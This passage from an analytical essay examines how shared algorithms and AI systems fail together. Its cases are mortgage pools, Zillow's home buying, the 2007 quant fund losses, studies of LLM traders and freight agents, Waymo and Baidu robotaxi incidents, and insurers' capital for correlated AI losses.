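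Hiring forces some exploration, because firms that can't get their first choice must try someone else. The objection still held when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates. Separate algorithms led to better hires than an ordinary shared one and left fewer candidates misjudged at the end. An ensemble led to much better hires than either and left about as many candidates misjudged as the separate algorithms. Real platforms also experiment on purpose, which reduces the problem further. The objection therefore applies to an ordinary shared algorithm, but much less to a well-designed ensemble.

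### Losses that have no fixed total

A fixed number of jobs limits how many people a hiring algorithm can exclude, but not how poor the hires can be. If ten firms share an algorithm that has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, there is a 10% chance that all ten hire badly at once, even though every job gets filled. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations compare average results, so they don't address this risk.

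An outage could even reduce the number of people hired, at least temporarily. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long HireVue outage could stall hiring at thousands of employers at once.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that their defence depends on the setting. One actor can win every film award, so a shared ranking could leave more actors with nothing. They argue that lending resembles hiring, because lenders have roughly fixed amounts to lend and will offer the money to someone else if they reject an applicant. That limits how many applicants get no loan, but not how many approved borrowers default together. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

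When an applicant is rejected, the job can go to someone else, but a failed rescue doesn't save another person instead. A flaw shared by 100 rescue centres can therefore lead to deaths at all of them. Likewise, a fault in every car of a fleet can cause many crashes, and investments can lose value together. In these cases, a common cause can change the size of the total loss as well as who bears it.

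## Mortgage pools, Zillow and trading funds in a shared market

Suppose a company owns 1,000 similar houses. A rise in interest rates might cut the value of them all by 5% at once. The company could also cause such a loss itself by trying to sell every house in the same month, since each sale would lower the price of the rest.

Both events make many bets lose together, but the losses grow at different rates as the number of bets rises. An outside shock takes the same share of each house's value however many the company owns, so a company with 100 times as many houses loses 100 times as much. When each bet lowers the value of the others, the loss per bet also grows with the number of bets. If each house the company puts up for sale lowers the price of all the houses it is selling by $20, selling 10 at once costs it $2,000, and selling 1,000 costs it $20 million.

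A developer who tests one AI agent alone would miss the losses that many copies cause one another, as when rescue teams all need the same few hospital beds.

### Pooled mortgages and falling house prices

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors slices of the payments, called tranches. Investors in the junior tranches took the first losses. Those in the senior tranche lost money only if an unusually large share of borrowers defaulted, which would hardly ever happen if defaults were close to independent.

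Analysts often estimated this risk with a one-factor model, which gives each borrower a score for financial health:

health of borrower i = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is a shared factor, such as the state of the housing market, and Zᵢ is the borrower's individual luck. M and every Zᵢ are independent draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold c, which analysts set to match the average default rate they expect.

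For any given M, borrowers default independently, as in the models that Frey and McNeil studied. In a very large pool, M alone therefore determines the share of borrowers who default:

share who default = Φ[(c − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)]

Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below x. In this model, ρ is the correlation between two borrowers' scores, which is higher than the correlation between their defaults.

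Suppose investors in the senior tranche lose money if more than 20% of borrowers default. In a very large pool, the chance of that is:

| Average default rate | ρ | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 15% | 0.05 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.20 | 26% |

With an average default rate of 5%, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a senior loss about 200 times as likely, although the correlation between actual defaults rises only from about 0.01 to 0.06. Underestimating the average default rate does even more damage. If analysts expect 5% of borrowers to default and the true average is 15%, the senior tranche is in danger even when ρ is 0.05, so an optimistic estimate is also a common cause of failure.

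Pools that mixed mortgages from many states looked safe partly because earlier housing downturns had mostly been regional. Then US house prices fell by more than a quarter nationally between 2006 and 2012. While prices were rising, borrowers who couldn't keep up with their payments could usually sell or refinance. Neither worked once a house was worth less than its mortgage, which happened to borrowers all over the country at once.

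Banks had also combined the riskier tranches of many pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided those into tranches as well. This second round of pooling offered much less protection than it seemed to. In the one-factor model, a tranche of a very large pool fails whenever M falls below a certain level. If 100 similar pools share the same M, their matching tranches all fail together, so combining them hardly reduces the risk.

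According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the rating agency Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12% chance that a CDO with its top rating would default within five years, but about 28% of these CDOs defaulted, more than 200 times the estimate. Correlation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the agencies also underestimated how many borrowers would default on average, but independent bad luck could not have produced a gap anywhere near this large.

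### Zillow's house purchases

The property website Zillow made a similar bet with its own money, and used an algorithm to help price it. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them a few months later. In its earnings call for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Group (2021) said it had originally aimed to be a market maker, a trader that earns a small margin on many purchases and sales without betting on the direction of prices. The plan required the average gain or loss per home to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

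If pricing errors had been independent, that target would have been easy to hit. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to US regulators, gives the median error of its public valuation model as 7.26% for homes that were not on the market. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 11%. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021. The average of that many independent errors would typically be off by only about 0.1%. This is a rough guide, because Zillow's offers didn't rely on the public model alone, but it shows that independent errors on individual houses would mostly have cancelled out.

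Zillow Group told investors that its return per home had gone from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. An average error of 6% is more than 50 times what independent errors would typically have produced, so something must have pushed the errors on thousands of purchases in the same direction.

Zillow announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. At the time it owned about 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy another 8,200, according to Fortune (2021). It had already written down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. These write-downs reached $407.9 million for the year. The Homes segment sold 15,436 homes that year and lost $881 million before tax, a total that also includes staff, marketing, interest and closure costs.

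House prices rose by an average of 17.5% from late 2020 to late 2021, as Input noted. Zillow's problem was having to forecast prices three to six months ahead. Its executives explained that prices rose faster than the forecasts in the first half of 2021, which made homes bought earlier unexpectedly profitable. Zillow then sped up its buying. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half, when Zillow had already agreed to pay too much.

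A buyer can lose money in a rising market. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today and is forecast to rise 6%, to $424,000, before it is resold. With $20,000 of costs, the buyer can pay $404,000 and break even. If prices rise by only 2%, the house sells for $408,000 and the buyer loses $16,000, or about 4% of the purchase price. A buyer who uses the same forecast for every house makes about the same loss on each.

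When an analyst on the call asked how much of the problem came from optimistic forecasts and how much from a swing in actual prices, the executives blamed forecasting. A comparison with Zillow's main rival, Opendoor, supports them. Opendoor also expanded rapidly in the third quarter, but *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021), an industry analysis, found that Opendoor's loss per home was shrinking while Zillow's grew.

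The slowdown still seems to have affected other firms. Zillow (2021) reported that the markup on resold homes fell significantly that quarter across all the companies in this business. But Zillow bought more than a third of the homes these companies purchased, so its own mistakes may account for part of the fall. One quarter is also a short period for comparing two companies. Most plausibly, a change in the market exposed a forecasting error, and that error caused most of the damage.

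Several other things could have moved many purchases together:

- Zillow bought homes faster than it could renovate them. The stock of homes on its books grew from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion in nine months, according to figures from Zillow Group. Delays stretched the period that each forecast had to cover.
- Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, which lowers the average return even if the errors are independent. This bias can't easily explain the profits in the second quarter, however.
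- Zillow's buying may have raised the prices it paid. Fortune (2022) thinks it probably did, although Zillow disputes that it was competing with ordinary buyers.

Zillow must have had little influence on national prices, because all the companies in this business together bought only 1.9% of the homes sold that quarter. Their share passed 10% in one major market, so a local effect is more plausible.

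Zillow's estimate of its losses was also wrong, but this time it was too pessimistic. It had expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses on its homes in the fourth quarter, but the annual total implies further write-downs of only about $104 million.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company could probably fix its forecasts in most markets. He closed the business because it needed to become 10 or 20 times bigger to be reliably profitable, and at that size a similar error could threaten the whole company. At 10 times the size, the third-quarter write-down would have been about $3 billion, nearly as much as the $3.2 billion Zillow held in cash and investments.

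### Trading funds that sold together

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful US hedge funds suffered record losses, even on days when the overall stock market hardly moved. Nearly all the worst affected used computer models to choose shares. They bought shares that their models rated highly and bet against an equal value of shares rated poorly, so a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. They also looked very well diversified because they typically held several hundred positions.

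Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, tried to work out what had gone wrong. They had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, it bought the previous day's worst performers and bet against the best:

weight of a share = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

This strategy earns money when prices bounce back and loses money when they keep moving in the same direction, as they do when a large owner is steadily selling. Its losses can therefore reveal a sell-off that nobody has announced. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) added records of individual trades and could date the selling to particular hours.

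| Date in 2007 | What happened, on Khandani and Lo's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| July | Portfolios of apparently cheap shares steadily lost value |
| 1 August | A brief sell-off lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 in the morning |
| 6 August | A longer sell-off lasted from the market's opening until 1 pm |
| 7–8 August | Model-driven funds lost heavily, and on the 8th traders who normally absorb such selling began to pull back |
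| 9 August | The S&P 500 share index fell nearly 3% and most of the funds kept losing |
| 10 August | Prices recovered much of the lost ground |

The following week, the press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in one week. One Highbridge fund was down 18% by 8 August, and a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, was down 8.7%.

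Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on investments linked to mortgages. Its trades moved prices against every other fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further.

Borrowing makes such a spiral much stronger. A simplified fund might hold $800 million of shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and $700 million of loans. If the shares fall 2%, the fund loses $16 million, leaving it with $84 million of its own money and $784 million of shares. To return to its original 8-to-1 ratio of shares to its own money, it must sell $112 million of shares, or about 14% of its holdings. Ten such funds would sell more than $1.1 billion at the same time.

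Suppose that after every 1% fall, these forced sales push prices down another 0.5%. The original 2% fall leads to another 1%, then 0.5%, and so on, for a total of 4%. If each 1% fall instead leads to a further fall of 1% or more, the spiral continues until new buyers arrive or the funds have nothing left to sell.

The rebound on 10 August fits this account well. If the shares had fallen because of bad news about the companies, their prices would probably have stayed low. Many funds missed part of the recovery because they had already sold. But Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they could not see who sold what, or why.

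### Why each fund's risk estimate was too low

David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, said at the time that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If the bank's estimates had been right, even one such day would have been practically impossible, so the estimates must have been wrong.

One reason is that a fund usually estimates its risk from past prices, which come from periods when similar funds were not all selling. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when a comparable spiral hit funds that traded bonds. A manager who tested such a strategy against the worst recent crisis would have concluded that it was safe.

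The positions were also connected because the same funds owned them. Shares in a bank and a shoe manufacturer will fall together if the same funds own both and have to sell, even if the businesses have little in common. Suppose a fund has 500 positions of equal size that are independent in normal times, and a sell-off gives every pair a correlation of 0.1. The 500 positions then provide only about as much diversification as 10 independent ones, and the fund's typical daily gain or loss becomes about seven times as large. A loss of 25 standard deviations, calculated as if the positions were independent, would be only about 3.5 standard deviations once the correlation is included.

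No fund could calculate this correlation from its own records, because it depended on what other funds owned and how much they had borrowed. Khandani and Lo note that few people realised how crowded these strategies had become. Competition had been shrinking profits for years, so funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. Each fund could regard this as a modest increase in its own risk, but it meant they would all have to sell more if prices moved against them.

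The funds' risk estimates also assumed, in effect, that somebody would always be willing to trade at a reasonable price. The 2008 follow-up suggests that this assumption failed. A simulated market-making strategy, which buys what others are rushing to sell, was profitable before and after that week but lost money during it. Its expected returns were higher the longer it held its positions. Patient traders with enough money could therefore have profited by stepping in, but many seem to have pulled back. Matthew Rothman, an analyst whom Khandani and Lo quote, concluded that the funds' risk models had not allowed for the possibility of "creating our own contagion".

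### Whether AI traders herd

AI could make markets more crowded if many people rely on the same few models. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of trading by language models, cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Of those users, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations.

Herding means many traders take the same position, either because they copy one another or because they react the same way to the same signals. Most of the evidence that AI traders herd less than people is about copying.

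Hansen and Lee (2025), in the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models repeat classic laboratory experiments on herding, in which traders with some private information act one after another and can see the earlier trades. The AI agents made more rational decisions than human participants had. They relied mainly on their private information and were less inclined to follow the market.

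Buying an asset because others have bought it can be a mistake, since the price may already reflect what they knew. Suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. After several purchases, the price has reached $80, which correctly reflects an 80% chance that the asset is worth $100. A trader whose hint is negative should lower that estimate to about 63% and sell.

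Copying other traders can be rational when prices adjust too slowly to what earlier trades reveal. Hansen and Lee found that AI agents could be led to herd in such situations if explicitly instructed to maximise profit. The agents' tendency to ignore the crowd therefore depends partly on their instructions, and a trading firm would presumably instruct its agents to make money. Hansen and Lee also found some human-like biases in the models.

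Relying on private information keeps traders independent only if they have different information. If 100 traders all get theirs by asking the same model about the same news, they will be right or wrong together, like Zhao's 100 bets on a single coin toss. The effect on the market is the same as if they had copied each other.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found signs of both effects. The study put language models into an experimental market in which human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly traded near the asset's fundamental value (the value of the payments it was due to make), and the majority forecast prices better than people had. This held both when one model controlled every trader and when different models competed. But the models' final portfolios varied less in value than those of human traders, which the researchers interpret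 as less variety in strategy. Such a market may be calmer on most days but more fragile if the models make the same mistake about what an asset is worth.

Other work suggests that even the calm isn't guaranteed. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) simulated a market of only AI traders and found that they behaved like human investors in several ways. But people's portfolios often reflect their stated expectations only weakly, partly because of inattention and trading costs, and the study did not find the same weak link in AI traders. That may make AI traders more consistent, but it could also let a shared change of opinion reach the market faster.

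The same study found that changes to the agents' instructions could steady the market, and it suggests that regulators could require safeguards in those instructions. Human markets don't have this advantage. But an instruction that every agent shares is also another possible cause of correlated failure. An instruction to sell after a 10% fall, for example, could recreate the spiral of 2007.

These experiments are much simpler than real markets. They also mostly leave out borrowing, which caused much of the damage in 2007, so an AI trader that behaves sensibly in them might still have to sell in a real market when its lender demands repayment.

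### How prices and capacity break up a consensus

Agents that agree at first may stop agreeing, because the market can make the popular choice less attractive. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested this in a simulated freight market. Each day for 30 days, 50 AI agents each chose one of 20 trucking companies to carry a load. The researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

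Each agent ranked three companies. The load went to the first choice if it had room, then to the second, then to the third. If all three were full, nobody carried the load and the agent bore a cost for the delay. Every company also adjusted its price daily:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (demand / capacity − 1)]

A company with three times as much demand as it could handle would raise its price by 20% for the next day, up to a fixed maximum.

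The agents largely agreed on the first day, before they had any history to copy. In the main version of the experiment, the most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the simulated market. Models from all three developers had the same favourite when Ezaki and colleagues gave them the same set of companies.

This agreement soon weakened. The three most popular companies received 79% of first choices on average on the first day and 42% by the end of the month, compared with about 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Many agents switched to cheap companies with few or no reviews, which gave those companies a chance to earn some.

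Capacity limits caused most of this correction, and prices mainly affected how quickly it happened. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite kept more of its customers on the second day but ended the month with about the same share. The correction also raised the average price that agents paid from 0.53 to 0.96 on the study's scale and halved their net benefit.

The market could not make up for every kind of uniformity. When all 50 agents ranked the companies by one fixed formula and could see all 20, only 23% of loads were carried, compared with about 90% for the language models. So the system needed some variety among the agents to work. But mixing models from the three developers had no clear effect, because the models favored the same companies.

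Showing each company's remaining capacity worked much better. It cut the top three companies' share of first choices from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the agents' net benefit, mainly because far fewer loads went undelivered. Agents could see that a popular company was filling up and choose another before a queue formed.

The first-day agreement is probably close to a worst case, because all the agents had nearly the same instructions and real companies would write their own. The trucking companies followed a fixed pricing rule, but real ones might try to exploit the agents' preferences.

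A freight market corrects itself because a popular company becomes fuller and more expensive, which sends customers elsewhere. In August 2007, falling prices, which would normally attract buyers, instead forced funds with large loans to sell even more, while the traders who might have bought were pulling back. Whether a market offsets or amplifies AI agents' shared preferences may therefore depend as much on borrowing, capacity and the supply of other traders as on the agents themselves.

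The benefit of showing capacity has a parallel in finance. Khandani and Lo expected any repeat of the 2007 sell-off in the near future to do less damage, because traders now knew how crowded the strategy was. Regulators are still trying to get such information about AI. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had also listed market correlations among the main risks from AI. It reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked much of the data they needed.

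## Robotaxi fleets

In Thoma's second main example, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches someone stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two people in it comes up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. As in the rescue case, Thoma thinks many people would reasonably be risk-averse and stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

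Over 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing would kill 200. Thoma puts the chance that changing kills more than 250 people at about 0.7%. The chance that it kills more than staying is about 0.01%, so the aggregation argument looks as strong here as it did for the rescue centres.

### When every car uses the same wrong estimate

These figures are based on an estimated 0.1% chance of a crash while changing lanes. Such a crash kills two people, so changing lanes is the better policy only if the chance of a crash is below 0.15%. The table shows the outcomes over 100,000 cases if every car uses the 0.1% estimate but the true chance is different.

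| True chance of a crash when changing lanes | Average deaths from changing | Average deaths from staying | Chance that changing kills more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 300 | 0.01% |
| 0.125% | 250 | 300 | 4% |
| 0.15% | 300 | 300 | about 50% |
| 0.2% | 400 | 300 | 99.9% |

The independence of crashes doesn't correct the mistake. If the true chance is 0.2%, independence makes it almost certain that the fleet will kill more people by changing lanes. Every car could easily share the same error, for example if they all run software that underestimates the speed of approaching traffic in heavy rain.

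Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 0.2%. As with the flawed rescue system, the riskier policy still causes fewer deaths on average (240 compared with 300), but it has a 20% chance of causing about 100 more than the other policy. The correlation between crashes that produces this risk is only about 0.00013. As with the backup pumps, such a small correlation matters because the harm is so rare. It makes 100,000 lane changes equivalent to about 7,000 independent ones, which would produce only about eight crashes.

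### What 271 million miles reveal

Most real crashes depend on local events. A driver who brakes too late in Phoenix has no effect on a cyclist in Atlanta, so a fleet's overall crash rate should stay close to its average, and that average should be measurable after enough miles.

The best evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's published safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's figures and treat the human rates as exact.

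| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo calculates these intervals with the usual method, which assumes that crashes are independent. If one fault caused many of them, the intervals should be wider, as they were for benchmarks with related questions. The results by area provide a partial check on that assumption. Waymo's cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in the five areas, and chance alone could easily produce that much variation. The human rates in the same areas ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. Even if clustering made the variance ten times as large, the interval for injury crashes would be roughly 74% to 90%.

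The average also seems fairly stable over time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 study of crash types, cites two peer-reviewed comparisons of Waymo with human drivers. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, close to the current figure. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's current data, 15 such collisions caused injuries, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Waymo had only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions than expected for human drivers, and these now account for nearly half of its injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

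The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police. This figure is based on 64 crashes, so its interval is wider, at about 59% to 75%. In San Francisco, the reduction was only 35%. Other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage that researchers would need to calculate their crash rates.

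The average crash rate per mile covers only the conditions the cars have driven in. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the data don't measure how the fleet would perform in a blizzard. Crash rates also leave out the harm cars can cause by standing still.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

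Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the requests had worked well in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But at about 5 pm the cars began sending far more requests than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars blocked intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

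A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose the remote workers can answer 100 requests a minute. They keep up when 90 arrive each minute, but at 120 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, a car that asks for help must wait 12 minutes. Waiting cars also add to traffic, which may lead other cars to ask for help.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the outage, though some had ordinary causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, reported that someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

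*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed fire crews at two emergencies, including the substation fire that had caused the outage, and one public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything, but it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

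Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations.

Stopping to request help was the cautious choice for each car, but it became dangerous because hundreds of cars did it in the same place on the same evening.

### The school bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped but in some circumstances set off again too soon, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all running the same software, so they shared the fault even though each incident involved a different car and bus.

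A software update apparently introduced the fault. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the affected software was released on 20 August 2025 and its replacement on 5 November. Every car had the new version by 17 November, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, so the whole fleet was repaired about three months after the faulty release and one month after the federal investigation began.

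Incidents continued after the update. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining two in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March. In one case that Land Line describes, the car drove past the bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to its question, a kind of mistake that correcting the driving software can't prevent.

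The Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The district recorded thousands of violations for passing stopped buses that school year, according to School Bus Fleet. Human drivers committed the vast majority, but they also drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does.

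### Baidu's cars in Wuhan and other failures in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of major roads across Wuhan. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database gives at least 100. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, triggering a safety response that stopped them where they were. Several drivers behind them couldn't react in time and hit them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the emergency button brought no effective help.

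Police reported no injuries, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Baidu halted its service throughout the city for about four months, then resumed it only in some outlying districts. By September it had not published a detailed explanation. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months. One company's failure therefore probably delayed its competitors as well. A draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves.

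Waymo had several more fleet-wide problems in 2026:

- In May it recalled its driverless cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) notes that all of them had already received an interim fix.
- In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction zones, as Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports.
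- On 4 July, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of its cars in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, but nobody reported any injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

### When a shared correction comes in time

Shared software also has a large advantage. Waymo can correct a fault across its whole fleet, whereas a person who learns to wait for school buses improves only their own driving.

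How much harm this prevents depends on how the harm arrives. Suppose a fault causes incidents one at a time. Each of n cars has a small chance h of an incident on any day, engineers recognise the fault after k incidents, and they then need t days to install a fix. Then

expected incidents before the fix = k + h × n × t

Fleet size doesn't affect the first term, the number of incidents before the fault is detected, because detection takes k incidents in a fleet of any size. If h is one in 1,000 per car per day and k is 5, detection takes about five days in a fleet of 1,000 cars and half a day in a fleet of 10,000. If the fix then takes ten days, the smaller fleet has about 15 incidents in total and the larger one about 105. The larger fleet has fewer incidents per car, but only a faster fix can reduce its total by much.

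The same reasoning makes the lane-changing problem less severe if the developer can watch the early results. Distinguishing a 0.2% chance of a crash from a 0.1% chance, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes roughly 16,000 lane changes. By then, changing lanes would have killed about 64 people, 16 more than staying would have. Without any correction, the difference would have reached 100. Learning from experience prevents most of the extra deaths, but not those that occur before the developer detects the mistake.

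The school bus fault fits this pattern fairly well. The incidents came one at a time over several months and none caused a collision, so Waymo could make its first repair before anyone was hurt. More incidents followed that repair, which suggests that a correction shared across the fleet can fall short if the fault was not diagnosed correctly.

In the blackout, by contrast, much of the harm occurred within a few hours. An update the next day could help in future outages, but it would be too late for the blocked ambulance. The remote workers who normally rescue stuck cars were themselves the bottleneck. In Wuhan, the cars stopped because they had lost their connection, so the company couldn't send them a correction.

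Updates can also spread faults, as the August release seems to have done and as a CrowdStrike update did to computers around the world in 2024. Developers can limit this risk by updating a few cars first. If a new fault affects each car about once in ten days, a trial on 100 cars will produce about ten incidents on the first day, compared with about 1,000 if a whole fleet of 10,000 were updated at once. But if the fault affects each car only once in 1,000 days, the trial will take about 50 days to produce five incidents. And a trial in normal conditions, however long, won't reveal how cars behave in a blackout.

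Protection against sudden failures has to be in place before they happen. Waymo had some warning of the storm that flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am. At least two cars still got stuck, but the disruption seems to have been much smaller than in December.

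An earthquake would come without such warning. San Francisco wants regulators to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, test them with the city and expand them as their fleets grow. The hotline problem had already occurred on a smaller scale in June 2025, when Waymo responded effectively only after five calls from dispatchers and a text from the mayor, and dispatchers were on hold again six months later.

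## Insurers and the pooling of AI losses

The insurance business depends on the aggregation argument. Home insurers, for example, rely on losses from fires in thousands of separate homes to roughly average out. If insurers refuse a type of risk, or charge far more than the average claim costs, they may doubt that the losses will average out. Their treatment of AI is therefore some evidence of how independent they expect its failures to be, though they also have other reasons to be wary.

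### How pooling saves capital

Suppose each policy has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. Claims cost an average of $10,000 per policy a year, so the insurer must charge at least that much. It also needs capital, money it holds for years with unusually many claims. EU rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

If an insurer must be able to pay its claims in all but the worst one in 200 years, a single policy with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim would require $990,000 of capital on top of its $10,000 premium. With 10,000 independent policies, the insurer would expect 100 claims a year, and about 127 in a one-in-200 year. Covering the extra 27 claims would require $27 million of capital, or $2,700 per policy.

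Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of developing a serious fault. In a year with a fault, 20% of the customers make a claim. In other years about 0.8% do, so each policy's overall chance of a claim is still 1%.

| Number of policies | Capital per policy if claims are independent | Capital per policy with a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
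| 100 | $30,000 | $190,000 |
| 1,000 | $9,000 | $190,000 |
| 10,000 | about $2,700 | $190,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about $260 | $190,000 |

With the shared fault, pooling 100 policies cuts the capital per policy to $190,000, but pooling a million cuts it no further. A one-in-200 year is now a year in which the fault occurs, and 20% of customers then claim, no matter how many there are. Pooling stops helping even though the correlation between two customers' claims is only about 0.04.

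Investors expect a return on the capital an insurer holds. If they expect 8% a year, an insurer with 10,000 policies must add about $220 to the $10,000 average claim when claims are independent, and $15,200 when a shared fault is possible. Customers would then pay about two and a half times as much in the shared-fault case for protection against the same average loss. A risk-neutral insurer would charge $10,000 in both cases, so real insurers are not risk neutral about losses that occur together.

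The insurer can instead exclude any claim caused by the shared fault, which is cheaper. It can then keep pooling the independent claims, while its customers bear the risk of the fault.

### One faulty update and thousands of claims

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world, about 8.5 million of them according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Insurers often cite the outage as a model for the damage a widely used AI system could cause, although the fault had nothing to do with AI.

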